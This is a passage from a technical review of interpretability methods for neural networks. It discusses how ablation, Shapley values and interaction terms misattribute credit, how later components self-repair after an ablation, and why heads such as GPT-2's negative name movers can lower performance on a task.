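*Perturbation Probing* (2026) also defends adding up single effects. It measures interactions between pairs of the most important neurons, 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The summed interactions on each prompt correlated at only 0.20 and 0.18 with what the single-neuron effects left unexplained. The paper concludes that the interactions are mostly noise and that ranking neurons by their single effects is a reasonable first approximation.

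This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test used only 16 prompts and included only neurons with large separate effects. With 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.6. Selecting neurons this way excludes pairs like the one in DNABERT-2, whose separate effects are tiny.

### Averaging over combinations

One reply accepts that a component's effect depends on the state of the others and takes the average over all those states. The standard way to do this is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the parts of a neural network. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the components in $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of component $i$, out of a set $N$ of $n$ components, is

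$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Equivalently, if we remove every component and then restore them one at a time, the Shapley value of component $i$ is the change in performance when $i$ is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

With two heads there are only two orders.

| Order of restoring | A's contribution if either suffices | A's contribution if both are needed |
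|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

By the same calculation, B gets 1.5 in each network. The credit now adds up to 3, as it should, and neither head looks irrelevant. But the scores are the same for both networks, even though their structures are opposite.

More accurate estimates of the Shapley values would not distinguish the two networks. By definition, the scores must add up to the total, and interchangeable components must get equal scores. Heads A and B are interchangeable in both networks and the total is 3 in both, so each head gets 1.5.

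For two components, the Shapley value is simply the average of NIE and PIE:

$$\phi_A = \frac{\text{NIE} + \text{PIE}}{2} = \text{PIE} + \frac{\text{INT}}{2}$$

With two components, the Shapley value gives each one half of their interaction. If the rest of GPT-2 small is treated as the second component, head 9.9 would get 1.43 and head 5.5 would get 0.55. Both scores seem fair, but they don't show that head 9.9 has a larger effect when the rest of the network is on the corrupted prompt, while head 5.5 has almost no effect unless the rest is on the clean one.

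Shapley values are good at finding components whose joint removal does the most damage. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and removed the highest-scoring ones with mean ablation. Removing 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. This may be enough for someone who wants to disable a behaviour. Premise 3 is still a concern for localisation, because removing filters that every class of image depends on would cause the same drop in accuracy.

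Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of filters, so researchers estimate them from random orderings. In a smaller image network with 2,976 filters, Ghorbani and Zou needed on the order of 100,000 samples with plain random sampling. They reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by no longer sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100. They also skipped the early steps of each ordering, when too few filters are working for the network to perform its task.

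*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses similar approximations to score attention heads on grammatical contrasts, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" against "Many girls insulted herself". Exact Shapley values are practical only for very small sets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) computes them for the three inputs of a single head, which have only eight combinations. The inputs are the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies.

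### Keeping the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of averaging it away, because it contains information about what a component does. This works in the two-head networks, where the Shapley value is 1.5 in both but INT is −3 in one and +3 in the other. In each network, the Shapley value and INT together recover both NIE and PIE.

In the IOI circuit, the combination of PIE and INT roughly separates the groups that Wang and colleagues had described:

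| Pattern | Heads that mainly show it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| PIE positive, INT negative | Name movers and the backups most like them | The head adds less when the rest of the network is working |
| PIE near zero, INT positive | Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads | The head matters only when later heads can use its signal |
| PIE negative, INT positive | Negative name movers | The head hurts, but less when the rest of the network is working |

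INT gives more information than a ranking, but its sign is ambiguous. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive INT, and only tests on pairs show how they differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction of each S-inhibition head with other heads in the circuit. It was negative for all 36 pairs with previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, because the S-inhibition heads use the information those heads supply, and positive for all eight pairs with negative name movers. For example, removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. INT is also unreliable for identifying backup heads (see "Compensation by the remaining components").

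The success on IOI is also partly circular, because the patterns are convincing for matching groups that Wang and colleagues had already found by removing whole sets of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that when a function is spread diffusely over components, an interaction may mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. For a capability that nobody has mapped, INT is probably best used to flag that single effects depend on context and to help choose which combinations to test next.

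### The cost of testing combinations

The only complete solution is to test every combination, and the number of combinations grows extremely fast.

| What to test in GPT-2 small | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 |
| Sets of three heads | 487,344 |
| All sets of heads | about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Pairs of connections | about 528 million |

Each test also has to run over many prompts. Testing every pair of heads is easily feasible for a model this small, but testing every set of heads is not.

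A clever search can't avoid the problem in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multilayer perceptrons with individual neurons as the units. They proved that finding a set of at most $k$ neurons whose ablation changes the network's output on a given input is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. The task stays hard for shallow networks, and none of the five kinds of approximation they considered makes it easy. Finding a small circuit that reproduces the network's output on every possible input is harder still.

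These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier problems, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. This is easy because a researcher can remove neurons in any fixed order until the behaviour breaks, and the last neuron removed is the required one. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, and another order may give a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated searches, which drop one component at a time, are effectively solving this easier problem.

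Researchers can also test whether a behaviour survives the removal of any subset of a small, specified set of components. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, few enough to test them all. This would distinguish the two-head networks, provided the researcher already suspects the right heads.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, have a cheaper approach for a similar situation. They remove a chosen set $S$ and then measure how much the effect of every other component $u$ changes. If $e_u$ is the component's effect in the intact network and $e_{u \mid S}$ is its effect after the removal of $S$, then

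$$e_{u \mid S} - e_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} \text{xINT}(R \cup \{u\})$$

The difference therefore includes every interaction between $u$ and the removed set, even the three-way and higher ones, without measuring them separately. If $S$ is the three name movers of the IOI circuit, there are 141 other heads, and the method needs 284 evaluations of the network. It gives only the sum of the interactions, so those with opposite signs can cancel.

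Gong and colleagues also prove that identifying a dormant backup sometimes requires removing the component it can replace. They construct a network in which a dormant backup and a useless component have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects, so no score computed from those measurements can distinguish them. The method doesn't identify which component the researcher must remove to reveal the difference.

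## Compensation by the remaining components

In the TransformerLens tutorial, head 9.9 contributed 2.99 of the 3.55 logit difference, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.63 because the rest of the network made up most of the loss. Researchers call this effect self-repair. After an ablation, other components' contributions change and offset part of the damage. The later components' inputs change but the weights do not, so no learning is involved.

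Ablation correctly measures how much worse the network does without the head, but it understates how much the head contributed before it was removed. Localisation claims are usually about that contribution.

### From the IOI circuit to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues first found this compensation in the IOI circuit, where GPT-2 small could still pick the right name after they removed all three name movers. When Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment, the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the total direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

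McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, when they removed whole layers during factual recall. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Both results came from narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary training text, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token:

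$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning its own term in the residual-stream sum. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very noisy. The repair for a single head could be a small fraction of the head's contribution on one token and exceed it on another, so that the prediction improved without the head. In early layers, the measured repair was often negative because later components did worse without their usual input. Ablation can therefore overstate an early head's direct contribution and understate a late head's.

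### Two mechanisms

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and described two mechanisms. The first is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the divisor shrinks from $S$ to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

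Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda think this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

How much normalisation matters depends on the metric. Removing head 9.9 shrank the divisor by about 4%. When the metric is a logit difference, this only rescales the 0.57 left after subtracting the head's own term to 0.59, so normalisation explains about 1% of the repair in that example.

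In the second mechanism, MLP neurons partly erase what an earlier head wrote. When the head is ablated, they have less to erase, so they subtract less from the right answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons account for most of this effect on any given prompt, but the neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair in general works like these erasing neurons. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states of the network, so a component that switches on when another is ablated looks the same as one that was responding in proportion to the other's output all along. The paper therefore varies how much of a signal it removes.

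The task is to answer "True" or "False" to a statement, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Every true statement has a false twin that differs in one fact. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the statement in the prompt, $a'$ its activation on the twin, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

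For a neuron with activation 3 on the statement and 1 on the twin, the doses are:

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +1 |
| An average over some dataset | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| The midpoint | 2 | 0 |
| The activation on the twin | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

At a dose of 0, the neuron carries no information about which of the two statements is in the prompt. At −1, it carries the wrong information at full strength. Zero ablation can go even further, giving a dose of −10 for a pair with activations of 2.2 and 1.8. The dose therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and the researcher doesn't choose it or usually know what it is. Mean ablation has the same problem, and with resampling the dose depends on the random draw. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

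### Counterweights and relays

The paper first identifies a core of one or two neurons in each model that strongly support the correct verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the twin prompt removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's margin for the right answer over the wrong one. Swapping the entire network would remove 200% of the margin, because the swap inserts wrong information as well as removing right information. The core therefore accounts for 26% to 28% of the full distance between the two prompts, which is the denominator used for activation patching.

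The next step is to hold the core at a chosen dose and measure the effect of a direction $r$ in a later part of the network, by replacing its activation with the one from the twin. Between doses of +1 and −1, the effect is close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's effect when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how that effect changes with the core's signal. The slope is positive for a relay, which passes on the core's signal and so helps less as that signal weakens, and negative for a counterweight, whose effect rises as the signal weakens.

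Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, which raises the logits of words such as "wrong", is a counterweight. Adding its effects on true and false statements gives a constant of −0.44 and a slope of −1.45.

| Dose to the core | Effect predicted by the line | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −1.89 | −2.14 |
| −1 (reversed) | +1.02 | +1.09 |
| −7 (far outside the natural range) | +9.75 | +3.94 |

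The neuron pushes against the core in every row. Normally the core favors the right answer, so the neuron's push lowers performance. When the core is reversed and favors the wrong answer, the same push raises performance. At a dose of 0, the line gives −0.44, so removing the core's signal makes the neuron much less harmful but not helpful. The line fails at extreme doses, where the response levels off, as the last row shows.

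According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, this neuron is not a backup, because it was already opposing the core before the ablation, and the ablation released that opposition. A researcher who ablated the core and looked for components whose effects had risen would probably still call the neuron a backup.

Of 81 directions downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These slopes show that the directions respond to the core, but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, the paper fitted a line to each direction's effects at three doses and used it to predict the effects at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a direction's range, and the predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the linear law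 is best understood as a good approximation.

Two further results suggest that the coupling exists before anyone intervenes. The slopes tend to be larger where a direction's input weights line up with the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, show the same response.

The paper repeated the test on IOI with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next largest. Backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, but adding 10.7 to the core made it nearly straight, so most of the curvature seems to have come from 10.7's own reaction.

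### Released opposition or a real backup

The main experiment covers one task and takes the verdict from a single token. The directions also come from a search for weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the rest of the network. The paper acknowledges both limits. Its only test on a different task is IOI.

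A more serious problem is that a negative slope doesn't imply opposition. In the two-head network where either head can produce the output of 3, head B has no effect while A is clean and an effect of 3 once A is corrupted. If A changes gradually between those states, B's effect follows a straight line with a constant of 1.5 and a slope of −1.5. B therefore meets the paper's definition of a counterweight, even though it never opposes the answer and produces the full output when A is corrupted.

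In a milder case from the paper, one direction in a Mistral attention head has a constant of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it helps by about 0.22 normally and about 0.39 when the core is reversed. The experiments are good evidence against backups that switch on only past some threshold. They support the idea of released opposition only for directions that lower performance in the intact network.

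Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair on IOI prompts comes from components opposing the right name less. They removed retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. In GPT-2 XL, removing the top ten led to 0.97 of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name (see "Components that lower performance") and now suppressed it less. The remaining heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the rest. Reduced suppression therefore accounts for about a third of the repair, though the 0.51 could also include reduced opposition from components that Gupta and colleagues didn't classify as suppressors.

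They also compared Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text. In each model, they removed retrieval heads whose combined direct contribution was roughly 0.8, then repeated the removal while holding other heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not compensate. The table shows four of the six models.

| Model | Contribution removed | Logit difference lost | Lost with backups held | Lost with backups and suppressors held |
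|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The two smaller models did slightly better without the heads that had been supplying the answer. When the backups and suppressors couldn't adjust, the models lost almost all of those heads' contribution, which is strong evidence that the adjustments had been offsetting the damage. In the 12B model, most of the damage reached the output even when these components could adjust.

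Part of the reason is that smaller models have more suppression to release, about 25% of the normal logit difference at 410M parameters compared with 5% at 12B. In the smaller models, the preference for the right name peaks in a middle layer and then falls before the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression develops to correct this overshoot, which would explain why a network can compensate for ablation even though it was never ablated in training. The trend with size suggests that ablation understates a component's importance less in larger models, but the evidence comes from a single, highly templated task.

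### Finding the heads that take over

Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, is the method of Gong and colleagues for finding backups that do almost nothing in the intact network. It compares each component's effect before and after the removal of a chosen set $S$ (see "Why effects measured one at a time do not add up"), and ranks each component $u$ by the growth in the size of its effect:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated alone})$$

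Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the logits move, with more weight on words the model gives a high probability. It doesn't measure the direction of the change, so the method works without a known right answer, but the score can't show whether a component has begun to help or hurt.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and checked whether the eight published backups ranked highly among the remaining 141 heads. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 by chance.

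| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

To test whether any sufficiently damaging removal would give the same result, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them disturbed the model. With the 16 best matches as $S$, the average fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

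They also tested whether the selected heads produce the compensation. After removing the name movers, they held the outputs of CoAx's top eight heads at their values from the intact network. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Changes in the selected heads' outputs therefore produced much of the compensation.

The 0.941 is weaker evidence that CoAx can discover unknown backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that Wang and colleagues chose the eight published backups because their direct effects exceeded a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed. CoAx looks for something similar after the same removal, so it should agree with those labels. In 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, Gong and colleagues compared CoAx with a direct measurement of how much each head contributed to the repair. The rank agreement was positive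 in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12, too weak to identify individual backups reliably.

Another problem is that some heads labelled as backups barely respond when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much this removal changes the effect of each published backup. For heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02. Other backups changed more. The effect of 10.2 rose from +0.05 to +0.31, and that of 11.2 rose from −0.36 to +0.24, so 11.2 went from lowering performance to raising it.

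Head 9.0's output can't change when the name movers are removed, because it is in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, where heads work in parallel, and the third name mover is in a later layer. Wang and colleagues' threshold measured the size of a head's direct effect after the removal, not how much it had grown, so a head that had been copying the right name all along could pass. These three heads look more like weaker name movers than like backups that become active only when the name movers are removed.

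### Small effects and missing components

Premise 4, that a small or negative effect marks absence, fails when other components compensate. In Pythia-410M, the retrieval heads contributed 0.80 to the logit difference but had a joint effect of −0.07. Anyone who took that effect as evidence of absence would exclude the heads that wrote the answer. A backup component can also have little effect in the intact network, even though the behaviour would depend on it if other components failed.

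Small ablation effects still provide some evidence when other components compensate. Rushing and Nanda found that repair is usually incomplete, so ablating a head with a large direct contribution will often cause a measurable loss when averaged over enough prompts. A small effect also doesn't imply a hidden backup. As Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, the contributions of the random heads they used for comparison stayed flat.

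An effect that grows after an ablation is also weak evidence that the component was part of the capability before the ablation. Gemma's neuron 7088 supports the right answer when the core is reversed but lowers performance in the intact model. A researcher who counted it as part of the mechanism for judging truth would need a reason to include components that work against the right answer.

Comparing a component's ablation effect with its direct contribution to the output can help researchers avoid ruling the component out by mistake. A large contribution with a small effect suggests that other components are compensating, which researchers can test by holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation. The comparison is less useful for early attention heads, which mostly act through later ones, and it misses dormant backups, because they contribute nothing until the components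 they can replace are removed.

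## Components that lower performance

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, so a component whose removal makes the network better at something needs explaining. The best-known examples are heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, called the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues passed names through a head's output weights and checked whether the same name was among the five most promoted words. For the name movers, it was more than 95% of the time. For the negative name movers, it was 98% of the time after the researchers reversed the sign of the weights, compared with 12% for an average head. These heads attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

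Wang and colleagues speculated that components that lower performance help the model "hedge", because the training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. But hedging is one of several possible explanations for a negative effect, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Reading | Why removing the component helps | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Useful suppression | The component weakens a kind of prediction that is right on this task but often wrong elsewhere | Its average effect on ordinary text is positive, and it hurts where the suppressed word was right |
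| Task conflict | The component supplies something that another task needs | Its effect is positive on some other named task |
| Plain interference | The component adds something that no task needs | Its effect is zero or negative on every task and on ordinary text, and random removals of the same size don't help |
| Dependence on other components | The component helps or hurts according to what the rest of the network is doing | Its sign changes, on the same prompts, after a change to other components |
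| Artefact | The intervention creates the effect | Its sign changes with the replacement value, or the gain disappears on new prompts |

The artefact test should come first, because the other tests depend on the sign being real. More than one reading can be true of the same component, as with head 10.7.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text instead of on IOI. They describe its main job in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

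1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next word will be "love", which has already appeared.
2. At the word "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love", because the residual stream there already contains that prediction.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

They checked the second and third steps in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, when the residual stream predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. The match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with the token's input representation, so the head seems to respond to predictions and not simply to repeated words.

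They then deleted everything the head does except lower the logit of the attended token, and kept that effect only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This trimmed head preserved 76.9% of the full head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. The figure depends on the metric. It is 82% for the net effect on loss and 45% for the size of the change in loss on each token. Similar trimming also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which makes the 76.9% result less distinctive.

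When McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head's direct path to the output, the loss on ordinary text rose. The head therefore helps on average, even though it lowers performance on IOI.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that earlier components give a copied word a probability of 90%, that there is only one alternative, and that the copied word is right in 70% of such cases. Suppressing the copied word to 70% has these effects on the loss:

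| | Share of cases | Loss without suppression | Loss with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied word is right | 70% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Copied word is wrong | 30% | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Average | | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The suppression makes seven out of ten predictions worse but still lowers the average loss, because the few confident mistakes had such high losses. Every IOI prompt belongs in the first row, since the right answer is always a name that has already appeared. A researcher who tests the head on IOI alone therefore sees only predictions that suppression makes worse.

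McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better. Most heads in the last three layers directly hurt more than a quarter of predictions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 hurt most predictions but help on average. Since so many heads are harmful on a large share of ordinary text, testing on a narrow set of prompts is likely to find some with negative effects.

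Two further results support the hedging idea. Head 10.7 makes the model's predictions less concentrated, and removing its direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that hedging may be only a side effect. The head may instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads, or a tendency to repeat the current word that comes from using the same matrix for input and output.

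The behaviour extends beyond names. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where the correct prediction continues the repetition, head 10.7 opposes the continuation more than any other head in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads whose attention best fits copy suppression are among the three most negative heads on IOI.

If 10.7 suppresses whichever name the model is about to copy, its effect should be positive on IOI prompts where earlier layers favour the wrong name. Wang and colleagues built prompts that could be used to test this. The prompts mention both names twice, by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the wrong name, "John", on 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of normal ones. Measuring 10.7's effect on the prompts where earlier layers favour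 "John" would show whether it suppresses the model's prediction or opposes the right answer.

### Writers and cancellers

A head can also hurt one task because it does something that a different task needs. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) examined heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. Earlier researchers called them function-vector heads because their average outputs add up to a vector that can make a model perform the task on a prompt with no demonstrations.

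Each prompt contained four examples and a query, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The model had to infer the hidden rule, which here is to answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7. One family of rules used comparisons like this, and the other depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Wang selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels. He then changed the demonstrated rule but not the query, and measured how much of the resulting change in the answer came directly from each head. A head is a writer if it moved the answer towards the right label by at least 5% of the full change, and a canceller if it moved the answer at least that far the other way. He found 54 writers and 27 cancellers across three Pythia models and two rule families, counting a head twice if it qualified in both families.

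He then fixed these labels and zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Rules and model | Intact | Without cancellers | Without writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | 54.6 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Comparison, 1B | 57.6 | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Comparison, 1.4B | 60.8 | 65.4 | 53.6 |
| Divisibility, 410M | 55.6 | 59.0 | 54.8 |
| Divisibility, 1B | 54.6 | 58.2 | 31.2 |
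| Divisibility, 1.4B | 56.2 | 59.8 | 55.6 |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six settings. Wang had assigned the roles using other prompts, so the gains don't come only from picking heads that happened to hurt accuracy on the test set. But the intact models score only 55–61% on a two-choice question, so these experiments provide little evidence about heads that oppose a capability the model has mastered.

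A small ablation effect can hide larger effects that oppose each other. For comparison rules in the 410M model, the writer heads' joint effect on the log-probability difference between the right and wrong labels was +0.25, and the canceller heads' was −0.29. Ablating both groups together changed the difference by almost exactly zero. A researcher who ablated all 14 heads at once would have concluded that they had nothing to do with the task.

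Wang also tested the same heads on other tasks. In Pythia-410M, head 11.4 opposes the right answer under both families of rules. When the model had to give antonyms, removing this head lowered the right answer's logit by 0.07, so the head helped slightly. It had almost no effect when the model had to name capital cities. The six cancellers from the comparison rules helped much more with antonyms, with a joint effect of +1.56, but still hurt performance on capital cities.

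The task-conflict reading predicts this result, because the same heads have opposite signs on two named tasks. Wang acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite clean, since the metric changed along with the task. On antonyms he measured only the right answer's logit, so a group of heads that raised the logits of many words would also appear to help. Repeating the test with a logit difference would settle this.

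The cancellers' opposition to the right answer depends on the content at the positions they attend to. For the most strongly opposing canceller in each setting, Wang kept the attention pattern but shuffled that content, which removed 52–83% of the head's direct effect against the right answer. Shuffling would not have weakened a head that added the same unhelpful vector to every prompt.

### Removing heads to improve a task

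Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for heads whose removal improves performance. They used three instruction-tuned models, each with about 3 billion parameters and either 576 or 672 heads. For every task, they zero-ablated each head separately, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every pair and every set of three among those ten. They then tested the best set on held-out examples.

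Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 13.1 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Writing short programs (MBPP) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The largest gain was on arithmetic, where SmolLM3's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, eliminating 44% of its errors. At most three heads were responsible. Some of the other gains are small in absolute terms. The 1.6-point gain on programming is only eight problems out of 500 and could easily be chance, but it is hard to attribute gains in all twelve cases to chance.

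Nguyen and colleagues also proved that successful training can produce such heads. Their model has to learn two tasks whose inputs use two of three variables, $U$, $V$ and $W$, each randomly set to +1 or −1. On task A the input is $(U, V, 0)$ and the right answer is $bV$. On task B the input is $(U, 0, W)$ and the right answer is $aU + cW$. The model therefore needs $U$ for task B, but $U$ is irrelevant to the answer on task A.

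The model is a simplified attention layer whose output is a weighted sum of the three inputs, with weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The average squared errors are

$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2 \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally can reach $w_1 = b$ and $w_2 = c$, but task A requires $w_0 = 0$ and task B requires $w_0 = a$. The total error is therefore lowest at $w_0 = a/2$.

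With $a = 2$, training therefore gives $U$ a weight of 1. On task A, this adds 1 or −1 to an answer that should not depend on $U$, so the squared error is 1. On task B, the answer contains $U$ where it should contain $2U$, so the squared error is also 1.

| | Weight on $U$ | Error on task A | Error on task B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After removing the head that carries $U$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

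Removing the head eliminates the error on task A and quadruples the error on task B. The trained network already had the lowest possible total error, so a head can lower performance on a task even when training has succeeded.

This works only if a single head carries $U$ and carries neither of the other two variables. The three heads could instead share the weight on $U$ in any proportion without changing the total error. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from very small random starting weights concentrates each variable in one head, with each of the three heads equally likely to get it. The chance that $V$ and $W$ both end up outside the head that carries $U$ is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$.

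It is unclear how much of the real gains this model explains. Its weight on $U$ must be the same for both tasks, whereas what a language model's heads do can depend on which task the prompt indicates. Nguyen and colleagues say their theory gives one possible mechanism and doesn't identify the cause in the three language models. A direct test would be to remove the three SmolLM3 heads and measure performance on other tasks. Conflict predicts a substantial drop on some other task, whereas plain interference predicts no such drop.

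### Signs that depend on the rest of the network

Even a head that writes the right answer can have a negative effect. Name mover 9.6 has a positive effect when patched into a corrupted IOI run, but removing it from a clean run raises the logit difference. The likely reason is that 9.6 also influences head 10.7, which suppresses the right name, "Mary". McDougall and colleagues broke down 10.7's attention to the right name and found that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contribute most to it. Removing 9.6 therefore weakens both the copying and the suppression of "Mary", and the logit difference can rise if the suppression falls by more.

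Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the effects of several heads in the IOI circuit change after the removal of others.

| Head | Heads removed first | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | The three name movers | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| 11.2 (backup name mover) | The three name movers | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | S-inhibition head 8.6 | −1.25 | −0.62 |
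| 11.10 (negative name mover) | S-inhibition head 8.6 | −0.83 | −0.41 |

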